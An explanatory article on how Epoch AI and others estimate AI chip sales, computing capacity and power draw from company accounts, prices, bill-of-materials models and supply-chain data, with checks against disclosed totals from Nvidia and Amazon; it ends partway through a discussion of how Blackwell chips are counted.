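# Open data on AI chip sales and what they reveal about computing capacity and energy use

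## What are open data on AI chip sales, and why do people count chips?

Open data on AI chip sales are estimates of how many AI chips companies have sold or delivered, published in files that anyone may download, check and reuse. They are estimates because the companies seldom disclose the numbers. The best-known collection is *AI Chip Sales* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Its staff infer chip numbers from company accounts, prices and press reports, then calculate how much computing power the chips supply, what they cost and how much electricity they can draw.

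An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Data centres house thousands of these chips. Nvidia calls its chips GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips, while Google has its TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon its Trainium series. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's H100 was priced at $34,000 when it was released in 2022. The most advanced AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

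### From the designer to the AI developer

Several companies help make each AI chip. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei are among the designers. Most of these own no chip factories and send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or maker of chips designed by other firms. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC joins the two in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

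Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro then mount the chips in machines and racks, which data-centre owners install. The largest owners, called hyperscalers, are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, by some definitions, Oracle. All but Meta rent out part of their capacity. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are at the end of the chain, and they train and run their models mostly on rented chips.

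Companies at every stage of the supply chain know how many chips they handle, but little of that information is public. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) covers the chip designers one by one. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter but does not consistently split it by chip model, though in late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave round totals for two generations of chips. AMD reports a single data-centre figure that combines AI chips with ordinary server processors. Google does not disclose TPU numbers, so outsiders use the accounts of Broadcom, the American chip company that handles the TPU's physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. For Huawei, only other analysts' estimates are available. A later account of the methods by Epoch AI adds two companies that disclose more. Amazon has since disclosed a volume for its Trainium2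 chip, and the Chinese designer Cambricon's annual report gives the number of units it makes and sells, but only as a total for all its products.

Less data is public further down the supply chain. TSMC must know how much silicon and packaging each customer orders, but outsiders have only its revenue and capacity figures and analysts' estimates of each customer's share. Server makers know what they ship, but none of Epoch AI's sales estimates starts from their figures. Server makers still affect the timing of the estimates, because Nvidia and other vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. That customer may be an assembler rather than the company that will run the chips.

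Data-centre owners publish their capital spending, but this covers far more than chips. Google's rose from $52 billion in 2024 to more than $91 billion in 2025, and the company does not consistently disclose how much of it is for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) names OpenAI as the only leading lab to have disclosed its computing capacity over time, and OpenAI gave it in gigawatts of electrical power. Developers often don't disclose even the type of chip they use. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of top models.

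### The case for counting

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) made the first full case for monitoring AI through its hardware. Several of its nineteen authors were then at OpenAI or the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the paper names Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as a forerunner. Its subject is compute, which means both computing capacity and the amount of calculation done with it. A US executive order of October 2023, which the next administration revoked, used both senses. It required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster exactly at the first threshold, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the second.

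People count AI chips because the number a company can get limits both the systems it can build and how many people it can serve. Sastry and colleagues report that the computation used to train notable AI systems had doubled roughly every six months and had grown by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Over the same period, the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which on its own would account for less than a hundredfold increase. Most of the rest came from developers spending more and running more chips at once. Running a popular model also takes thousands of chips.

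The other half of the argument is that compute is easier to observe than anything else that goes into AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, and nobody has a good measure of researchers' talent. Chips are physical objects, and whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, in eight-chip machines that draw 10.2 kilowatts each, needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide in an ordinary office block. Chips can also be counted, and each has a published specification for its speed and memory. Finally, very few firms make them. One foundry produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, one company made the lithography machines, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

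This last point probably matters most for counting chips from outside, because it means that the accounts of a handful of designers cover most of the world's supply. It has held up reasonably well. By late 2025, Epoch AI put Nvidia at about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of their computing power. That is well below the earlier figure of 90%, but the later figure also includes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. TSMC still makes nearly all of these chips. Huawei is the exception, because American export controls cut it off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain that outsiders know less about.

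Chips can be counted, but that does not mean anyone has counted them. An inspector in a data centre could do so, while a member of the public with a set of quarterly accounts can only estimate. Sastry and colleagues call estimates from public information too coarse to suffice alone, so they also discuss compulsory reporting and an international chip registry. They also concede that knowing who owns a cluster does not reveal what its users run on it, that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, and that some specialised models could do serious harm with little compute. A chip count is therefore a much better measure of capacity for large, general-purpose AI than of danger.

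### Adding unlike chips together

Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count misleads. Epoch AI therefore converts each type into H100-equivalents (H100e), with Nvidia's H100 as the yardstick because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion is

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second).

8-bit numbers are a short, low-precision format that AI developers now use widely. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). These figures come from specification sheets, and a chip's performance relative to an H100 may be higher or lower in practice.

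Shipments are the chips delivered in a given period. For the first quarter of 2022, You and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped about 148,000 of its older A100 chips, with a 90% interval (the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true number) of 113,000 to 191,000. Because an A100 is slower than an H100, those chips equal about 47,000 H100e. Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match the calendar, so this entry leaves out most of January.

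The stock of AI chips is the number delivered so far minus the number retired. By the end of 2025 it was roughly 20 million chips from the five largest designers, according to Epoch AI. That figure includes retired chips. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them because AI chips last for several years and sales have grown so fast that the last two years' shipments would make up most of the total anyway. Chips are also delivered weeks or months before they are used, so some of the stock at any moment is not yet installed.

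### Paid estimates and open ones

Chip counting predates Epoch AI. Firms such as SemiAnalysis, Omdia, IDC and TrendForce sell semiconductor research to clients, and the public sees fragments of it, often second-hand in the press. Some of these fragments are hard to use. SemiAnalysis has published a chart of how quickly Amazon's Trainium production grew but not the volumes, and You and colleagues had to read the growth rates off a digitised image. Omdia put Amazon's 2024 output at 1.3 million chips without separating the models, although the older ones have about a quarter of the power of Trainium2. For Huawei's 910C chip in 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units and the brokerage Bernstein 350,000, and a reader without access to the full research has little way to find out why the estimates differ.

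Open data lets readers inspect the figures for themselves. Epoch AI publishes its figures as spreadsheet files, along with the code for its main models and a written account of its assumptions. Its Creative Commons Attribution licence allows anyone to use, copy and redistribute the data, including commercially, if they credit the source. GDELT Cloud, a data service, offers the chip sales figures to customers on some of its subscription plans.

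Epoch AI also records its corrections in a public changelog. Three weeks after the launch, it revised its model of Google's chips following comments from experts. The estimated number of TPUs rose by about 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%, because the new version assumed that Google had switched to faster chips sooner. The same update reported a bug in the Nvidia code. In March 2026, a disclosure from Amazon led Epoch AI to cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Being able to see these changes is an advantage over relying on a figure in a newspaper, but the changes also show how uncertain some of the entries are.

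The open figures depend on paid research more for some companies than for others. Epoch AI relies significantly on the analysts' research that becomes public, and it warns against treating its work as a substitute for proprietary research. Its Nvidia estimate is based mainly on audited revenue, and an outsider who doubts it can divide that revenue by a different chip price. Its Huawei estimate combines other people's numbers. The published spreadsheet shows how they were combined but adds no new evidence about how many chips Huawei made.

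### Epoch AI's three datasets

Epoch AI has published three datasets about largely the same chips, one on sales, one on ownership and one on use. A Trainium2 chip at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, counts towards Amazon in the sales dataset because Amazon designed it, and in the ownership dataset because Amazon owns it. In the use dataset it counts towards Anthropic, because Anthropic runs its models there.

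Epoch AI released the sales data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the chips sold to date had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100e and would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the servers and buildings around them. Epoch AI believed this was the most complete public picture of the world's AI compute so far, and it had no obvious rival.

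At launch the dataset covered Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. Epoch AI later added Cambricon. It says the original five account for the large majority of global AI computing capacity. The dataset omits several companies that design AI chips, including Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq and SambaNova. Epoch AI also leaves these five out of a companion dataset on chip components. Nvidia's gaming and car chips are out of scope, and Epoch AI counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade Nvidia data-centre chip, as zero because so little information exists about them. The total is slightly lower because of these omissions and higher because it still includes retired chips.

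Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published on 6 April, divides the same stock among the five big American hyperscalers, other cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI and, as a single group, all customers in China. Nine days later Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which had inflated the total by around a million H100e, or about 5%. At the end of the month it added an estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China.

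Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) dates the data on users to 3 September 2026, and they were announced publicly six days later. They estimate the computing capacity available to OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), each with a 90% interval. Most of these developers do not say which chips they have, so the estimates rely on power capacity and spending, and those for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. All five developers are American. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that Epoch AI also wants to cover the leading Chinese labs, and that they are missing because its researchers know the American industry better.

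## How are chip numbers estimated when companies do not publish them?

Most estimates of chip numbers start from money. Companies listed on a stock exchange must publish their revenue, and analysts, journalists and customers let out something about prices. Dividing one by the other gives a number of chips:

units of a chip model = revenue × that model's share of the revenue ÷ average selling price.

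The average selling price is the mean amount the seller receives per chip, which can be well below any public price because the largest customers get discounts. Of the three inputs, only revenue comes from audited accounts, and for some companies even revenue does not. The other two are judgements, and errors in them directly affect the chip count. If the true price is $25,000 and the estimator uses $30,000, the count will be a sixth too low.

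Epoch AI applies this formula directly to Nvidia and AMD, according to its *Methodology* for the sales dataset. For Google, it has to start from a supplier's accounts, and for Cambricon, it works out the price from the number of units. It does not use this method for Amazon or Huawei.

### Nvidia

Nvidia is the easiest case because it reports a figure close to its revenue from computing hardware. Its accounts divide data-centre sales into computing and networking (the cables and switches that link chips). In fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, computing brought in $102.3 billion. That figure includes software and cloud rental, but these amounted to only about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch AI therefore treats 95–99% of computing revenue as hardware, or about $99 billion at the midpoint.

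Nvidia's earnings commentary supplies most of the evidence for splitting that sum between chips. The company reported $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. China accounted for about 13% of revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI assigns that share to the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls. The rest goes to the H100 and the H200, an H100 with more memory. With a price from the middle of each of Epoch AI's ranges, the year works out roughly like this:

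| Chips | Revenue | Price per chip | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75 billion | $28,200 | 2.7 million |
| H20 | $13 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million |

Epoch AI does the calculation quarter by quarter and with ranges instead of single prices, but gets a similar result. Its January 2026 table of estimates lists 2.67 million H100s and H200s and 0.96 million H20s for calendar 2024. Dividing the whole $99 billion by the H100's price, without separating the H20s, would give 3.5 million chips instead of about 4 million. It would also hide that roughly a quarter of the chips were H20s, which supplied less than 5% of the computing power.

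Nvidia has never said how many of the chips were H200s, so Epoch AI counts them together with H100s. This hardly affects the total in H100e, because the two differ mainly in memory, but it makes the price less certain. The extra memory in an H200 costs Nvidia about $1,000, which would add about $4,000 to the price at the company's usual profit margin.

Prices are generally the less reliable input. In March 2024 CNBC reported that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, without saying whether this meant the chip alone or a share of a server. Six months later the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis saying that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 after recent price cuts. Epoch AI used reports like these to estimate prices of $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023, when buyers faced a shortage, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024, and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. It set the last two ranges somewhat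 higher than the press reports suggest, partly to fit a total that Nvidia's chief executive had disclosed.

The other reason for the upward adjustment is that Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so its revenue includes other parts. One cost breakdown put the price of an eight-chip H100 server about 38% above that of the eight chips alone. If Nvidia sold all its chips this way, dividing its revenue by a bare-chip price would overstate the count by 38%. The actual effect is probably much smaller. A 2023 article estimated that complete servers made up 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, with other server makers assembling the rest, which would put the extra parts at less than 10% of revenue. Some of those parts also count as networking. Epoch AI makes its price ranges wide enough to allow for servers rather than modelling them separately.

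This problem is harder to avoid for Blackwell, because customers mostly buy the chips in racks of 72. SemiAnalysis priced a rack of B200s, the first main Blackwell chip, at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately. Epoch AI thought the evidence supported $35,000 to $40,000 per chip but used $33,000 to $42,000, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening". For the B300, a later version with about 100 gigabytes more memory, it added 10–20%.

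A smaller difficulty is that Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so they do not match calendar quarters. Epoch AI converts them by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. The quarter that ended on 26 January 2025 had 65 of its 91 days in 2024, so Epoch AI assigns about 71% of its chips to 2024. The constant-rate assumption is inaccurate for a new product whose sales are rising from week to week, as Blackwell's were that winter, so the method probably assigns too few Blackwell chips to January.

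Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists 541,000 B300s for the third quarter of 2025 and 180,000 for the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure covers less than four weeks, because Nvidia's latest accounts at the time stopped at 26 October. The table marks such entries as incomplete, but anyone who downloads the file and plots the columns could easily miss the label and mistake the drop for a collapse in sales.

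### Google's TPUs

Google pays Broadcom for its TPUs, so Broadcom's revenue includes those payments. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter, but this combines networking chips with the custom AI chips, or XPUs, that it develops with customers. Its managers have told investors that XPUs make up roughly 65–70% of the total. In fiscal 2024 the total was $12.2 billion, which gives about $8 billion to $8.5 billion for XPUs.

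Estimating Google's spending then requires subtracting what Broadcom's other XPU customers spent. In 2024 the only other large one was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. That figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch AI estimated Google's 2025 payments to Broadcom in several ways. Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, and 65% of that is $13 billion. Analysts' estimates suggested that Google accounted for about 90% of the $13 billion, or roughly $12 billion. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75%, and if its payments to Broadcom rose at the same rate, they came to $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts' models gave $11 billion to $13 billion. The agreement is reassuring, though the analysts probably relied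 on the same Broadcom statements.

The next step is to divide by the price of a TPU, which neither Google nor Broadcom publishes. Epoch AI therefore estimates the price by adding Broadcom's profit to what the chip costs Broadcom to make. It estimates that cost with a bill-of-materials model, which adds up the costs of the processor silicon, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the advanced packaging, and auxiliary parts such as the circuit board.

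Epoch AI has described a detailed model of what Nvidia's B200 costs to make. A B200 contains two dies, or pieces of processor silicon, of about 800 square millimetres each. TSMC cuts them from 12-inch wafers, for which Epoch AI assumes a price of $17,000. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of that size. Epoch AI thinks that between 40% and 70% of them work, most likely 60%. At 60%, a wafer yields 36 working dies, enough for 18 chips, so the silicon costs roughly $940 per chip. The chip's 192 gigabytes of memory, at about $15 per gigabyte, cost about $2,880.

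Packaging has no public price, so Epoch AI takes TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging, estimates how much of it comes from Nvidia, and divides that amount by the number of Blackwell chips it expects Nvidia to ship. The cost model therefore already uses a chip count as an input. Some packages fail their final test, and TSMC cannot recover the dies and memory inside them. Epoch AI allows for a failure rate between 5% and 35%. If one in five fails, the dies and memory cost about $4,800 per working chip instead of $3,820.

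Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, including about $1,100 for packaging as well as the cost of auxiliary parts (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). The estimate covers only the chip module, not research, software or the rest of the server. Because memory makes up about half the cost, the estimate goes out of date when memory prices or capacities change. Epoch AI found that memory's share of component spending by the four large American chip designers rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

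To get from cost to price, Epoch AI uses the seller's gross margin, the fraction of the selling price that remains after production costs:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin).

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is uncertain. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%, but in 2025 Broadcom repeatedly said they earned less. The bank UBS estimated 55%. On a later earnings call Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45–50%. Epoch AI takes 60% as its central value and 50–65% as the range, so the $1,000 chip could sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860.

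An error in the margin changes the estimated price more when the margin is high. At 75%, Nvidia's overall margin, the price is four times the cost, and at 80% it is five times. Applying these margins to the B200's cost, which is itself uncertain, gives a price between $22,800 and $36,500. Epoch AI considers this method less credible than using financial reporting, and for Nvidia it uses the bill of materials only to supplement reported prices.

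Epoch AI has little choice but to estimate TPU prices, and its estimates look reasonable. A semiconductor research firm independently priced three of the four models at $3,000, $6,000 and $4,000, close to Epoch AI's medians of $2,700, $6,000 and $4,100. The two disagree about the newest model, the TPU v7, which the firm priced at $8,000 and Epoch AI at $12,000. The Information's report of $12,000 and another analyst's figure of $13,000 support the higher price.

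### Which chips did Google buy?

The last input is the product mix, and it can change the answer more than all the others. Suppose that Google had spent the whole $12 billion of 2025 on a single type of TPU. The median prices from Epoch AI and the H100-equivalents in the January 2026 table from Epoch AI give four very different results:

| TPU model | Price | Chips for $12 billion | Computing power |
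|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million H100e |
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million H100e |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million H100e |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million H100e |

Assuming that Google bought v6e chips instead of v5e chips would cut the estimated number of chips by a third and triple the estimated computing power. The analysts' spending range of $11 billion to $13 billion changes the result by only about 8% either way. Even if Google's exact spending were known, its computing capacity would still be uncertain by a factor of three if nobody knew which chips it had bought.

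Experts consulted by Epoch AI provide some evidence about the mix of TPU versions. They say that production follows a "one chip at a time" pattern, with far less overlap between generations than at Nvidia. There are two parallel tracks, one for the cheaper chips for running models, such as the v5e and then the v6e, and one for the larger training chips, the v5p and then the v7. Google's announcements give approximate dates for the switches, but they tend to come late. The v5e, for example, was probably in production several months before Google previewed it in August 2023. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, the v6e makes up about 87% of the TPUs for 2025, counted up to 2 November.

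Estimates of computing power can depend heavily on the assumed timing. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, when Epoch AI revised the timing in January 2026, its estimate of the computing power of TPUs rose by 36%, while its estimate of their total cost to Google rose by less than 3%.

More recent data show the same effect on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The average TPU shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

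Broadcom's accounts have also become harder to use. The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips* reported in September 2026 that six custom-chip customers were behind most of the growth in Broadcom's AI revenue, so subtracting one disclosed payment from Meta no longer isolates the revenue from Google. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom began shipping OpenAI's first chip around the same time, along with a new TPU, the v8i. The v8i needs its own cost estimate. Some TPUs now go to customers other than Google. Epoch AI noted that Broadcom and Google had decided to sell them directly to Anthropic and to cloud companies, with deliveries likely to begin in 2026.

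Epoch AI estimated TPU numbers for the first calendar quarter of 2026 from Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for its second fiscal quarter. It deducted 40% for networking, assumed that TPUs made up 85% of the remaining $6.42 billion, and applied its usual prices and chip mix. The resulting estimate of 441,000 TPUs is imprecise, with a 90% interval from 261,000 to 628,000.

### AMD and Cambricon

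Estimating AMD's chip numbers takes one more step than estimating Nvidia's because AMD's accounts combine AI chips with server processors. AMD has said that its Instinct AI chips earned more than $5 billion of the data-centre division's $12.6 billion revenue in 2024, and that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI estimates the other quarters to be consistent with these two figures. It has less information for 2025, and could only estimate the Instinct share of second-quarter revenue at 25–40% of $3.24 billion, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The price of the main 2024 chip, the MI300X, is also uncertain, at $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft reportedly paying the low end. These uncertainties have little effect on the world total, since Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists about 480,000 AMD chips for 2024, compared with 3.8 million from Nvidia.

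The Chinese company Cambricon does publish how many units it sells, 117,436 in 2025, but the total includes small, cheap chips for "edge" devices outside data centres. Epoch AI first looks at 2024 to estimate how many were AI chips for data centres, which in practice means one model, the Siyuan 590.

Cambricon reported that its production grew by 409.84% in 2025, to 127,673 units. Dividing by 5.0984 gives about 25,000 units for 2024, which matches outside estimates of Siyuan 590 shipments that year. The company also reported that unit sales grew by 201.57%, which implies sales of about 38,900 units of all kinds in 2024. The difference, roughly 13,900 units, must be edge chips. Revenue from edge products was 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan per chip, which is a plausible price for a small embedded part but far too low for a data-centre chip.

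In 2025 edge revenue fell to 3.39 million yuan. At the same price per chip, that means about 7,200 edge chips, and subtracting them from the total of 117,436 leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s. Dividing the data-centre revenue of 6.48 billion yuan by the number of 590s gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan, or $8,500. This is slightly below the market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan given in press reports from September 2025, which is plausible because the company's biggest customers get discounts.

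The 2024 estimate relies on a weak assumption. Cambricon's production total covers all its products, so the calculation only works if nearly everything it made that year was a Siyuan 590 and the edge chips it sold came from existing stock. Reported purchases support the estimate of 25,000, however. Cambricon's largest customer provided 79.1% of its 2024 revenue. Many observers believe this was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, or 80% of 25,000. Assumptions about edge chips hardly affect the 2025 estimate. If edge chips had sold for half the assumed price, there would have been twice as many of them, but the count of AI chips would fall by less than 7%.

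### Monte Carlo models

Nearly every input so far is a range, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo models to estimate chip numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Google. The computer draws a random value for each input, with likelier values drawn more often, and calculates the number of chips. It repeats this many times. The median result is the published estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the 90% interval. Combining the lowest revenue, the smallest share and the highest price would give a count that is much too low, because those three values are unlikely to occur together.

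The estimator has to choose how likely each value within a range is. For the parts of a B200, Epoch AI mostly uses triangular distributions, which need only a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. For prices, it uses log-normal distributions, which treat errors as proportions, so half the central price is as likely as twice the central price. The central price is the geometric mean of the low and high prices, which is the square root of their product. For H100s in 2024, that is √($25,000 × $32,000), or about $28,300.

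Uncertainty about the price of H100s and H200s would by itself make their estimated count uncertain by about 13% either way. Epoch AI's January 2026 table gives a count of 551,000 for the first quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval from 467,000 to 647,000, or about 18% either way. Independent errors combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the remaining inputs together would contribute about 12%. Price is the largest source of uncertainty, followed closely by the split of Nvidia's revenue.

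Other intervals are much wider. Epoch AI says that for most of them, the top is about twice the bottom. The estimate for Google's v7 in the third quarter of 2025 ranges from 24,000 to 78,000 chips, because production was just starting and a shift of a few weeks would change the number drastically. For the v5p in the previous quarter, at the end of its run, the interval is 9,000 to 53,000.

These intervals depend on the ranges people chose as inputs. When Epoch AI revised its TPU model in January 2026, it lowered its range for Broadcom's margin in fiscal 2023 from 65–75% to 55–70%. The old range was evidently too narrow, and random sampling could not have revealed that. For Huawei, Epoch AI had no revenue model to sample from. In notes in its January 2026 table, it describes the unit intervals as "relatively unprincipled" and advises readers not to take them too literally.

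Users of the file cannot tell from the quarterly intervals alone how wide the interval for a full year should be. If Epoch AI has set the H100's price too high in one quarter, it has probably done so in the next as well, and those errors accumulate over the year. Errors about when Google changed from one TPU to another tend to cancel out, since a chip wrongly counted in the first quarter is missing from the second.

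### Counting from wafers, packaging and memory

All these methods rely on what somebody paid for the finished chips. It is also possible to count from the supply side, using the scarce components that go into them. With packaging, for example,

chips = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × fraction that pass testing.

Someone who knew how many wafers TSMC had packaged for Nvidia could estimate the number of Nvidia chips made without knowing the company's revenue or prices. If 16 packages fit on a wafer and 95% pass testing, a thousand wafers make about 15,200 chips.

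TSMC does not publish that number, so the total supply has to be estimated as well. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Components dataset covers three components, each from different evidence:

- **Processor wafers.** TSMC reports its revenue for each generation of manufacturing technology, which Epoch AI divides by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025 the 3-nanometre generation brought in about $8 billion, which at $20,000 per wafer means 400,000 wafers. TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for such advanced chips, so the world total comes to about 445,000.
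- **Advanced packaging.** Trade publications put the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI chips, at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI draws a straight line between these points.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** The manufacturer Micron put the world market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. For single quarters, Epoch AI divides one manufacturer's memory revenue by its estimated market share.

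Epoch AI uses these totals to check the chip numbers in its sales dataset, not to count chips from scratch. It works out how much of each component those chips would have required and compares that with the supply. The exercise is therefore a test of the sales figures and only partly an independent estimate.

The test works only if the components and the chips are from the same period. TSMC finishes the processor silicon about ten weeks before a designer sells the chip, so Epoch AI assigns ten-thirteenths of a quarter's silicon to the quarter before. For packaging and memory, it assumes eight weeks and assigns two-thirds to the quarter before. Epoch AI also has to include chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026. Accountants value inventory at production cost, so Epoch AI divides the relevant part by its bill-of-materials figure,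 not the selling price.

Epoch AI could check its cost model against a write-off by Nvidia. When the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $1.9 billion of stock that it could no longer sell. At Epoch AI's estimated production cost, this corresponds to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that independent reports gave for the number of H20s affected.

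The main comparison sets an upper limit on the sales estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value. If the capacity figures are right, the true number of chips could hardly have been more than about 15% higher overall than estimated, because TSMC could not have packaged them. The lower limit is much less certain. Lower sales would leave more capacity and memory unaccounted for, and that remainder could be idle capacity, stockpiled parts or chips from other designers. Processor wafers provide no useful limit, since the four companies used only about 10% of them.

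The upper limit also depends on the assumptions. In a shorter analysis of the same year, Epoch AI put the four companies' share of packaging at over 90% and their share of processor wafers at about 12%. It assumed a gap of 16 weeks between processor silicon and shipment, compared with ten in the longer analysis, and it treated unfinished chips differently. Estimates for single quarters are even more sensitive to the assumptions. In early 2025 the chips appear to have required 99% of the available packaging, and a meaningful share of the simulated cases went above 100%, which is impossible.

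Estimates from supply-chain analysts provide another check on Epoch AI's sales data. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and the sales data imply 187,000. For AMD in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 52,000 wafers, and the sales data imply 55,000. TrendForce estimated that Nvidia took 68% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 69%. If Epoch AI had badly miscounted Nvidia's chips, its wafer and memory estimates should have been off by a similar proportion. The agreement is therefore good evidence for its chip counts, provided the analysts did not derive their numbers from Nvidia's revenue. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders cannot rule that out.

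The match is poorer for Google. JP Morgan attributed 70,000 packaging wafers to Broadcom in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, while Epoch AI's TPU estimates imply 51,000 and 81,000. Some of the difference may be chips that Broadcom made for Meta and others. Global Semi Research put Google's own demand in 2025 at about 80,000 wafers, almost the same as Epoch AI's figure. The 2024 gap is more than a third of Epoch AI's estimate, and it is unclear how much of it comes from other customers and how much from TPUs that the revenue method missed.

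## How close have the estimates come to the real figures?

Nvidia and Amazon have both released chip totals that can be compared with Epoch AI's estimates. The estimates agree fairly well with Nvidia's figures, although that test was less independent than it looks. Epoch's first estimate for Amazon was nearly twice the real number.

| Chips | Estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
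| Nvidia H100 and H200, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

Cambricon's annual report contains unit numbers too, but Epoch AI builds its estimate from them, so they cannot test it.

### Nvidia's six million Blackwells

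In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October. Both figures exclude China. A Blackwell chip has two dies in one package, and small print on Huang's slide shows that he counted each die as a GPU. Epoch AI therefore halves the Blackwell figure to 3 million, to match how the industry usually counts chips.

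Multiplying the 6 million by the performance of a whole Blackwell would give about 15 million H100e instead of 7.6 million. The higher figure is as much as Epoch AI's first estimate for all the AI chips in the world. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of Nvidia GPUs by owner, adds to the confusion. It states that it counts dies but treats a 72-chip rack as 72 GPUs, which is the number of packages.

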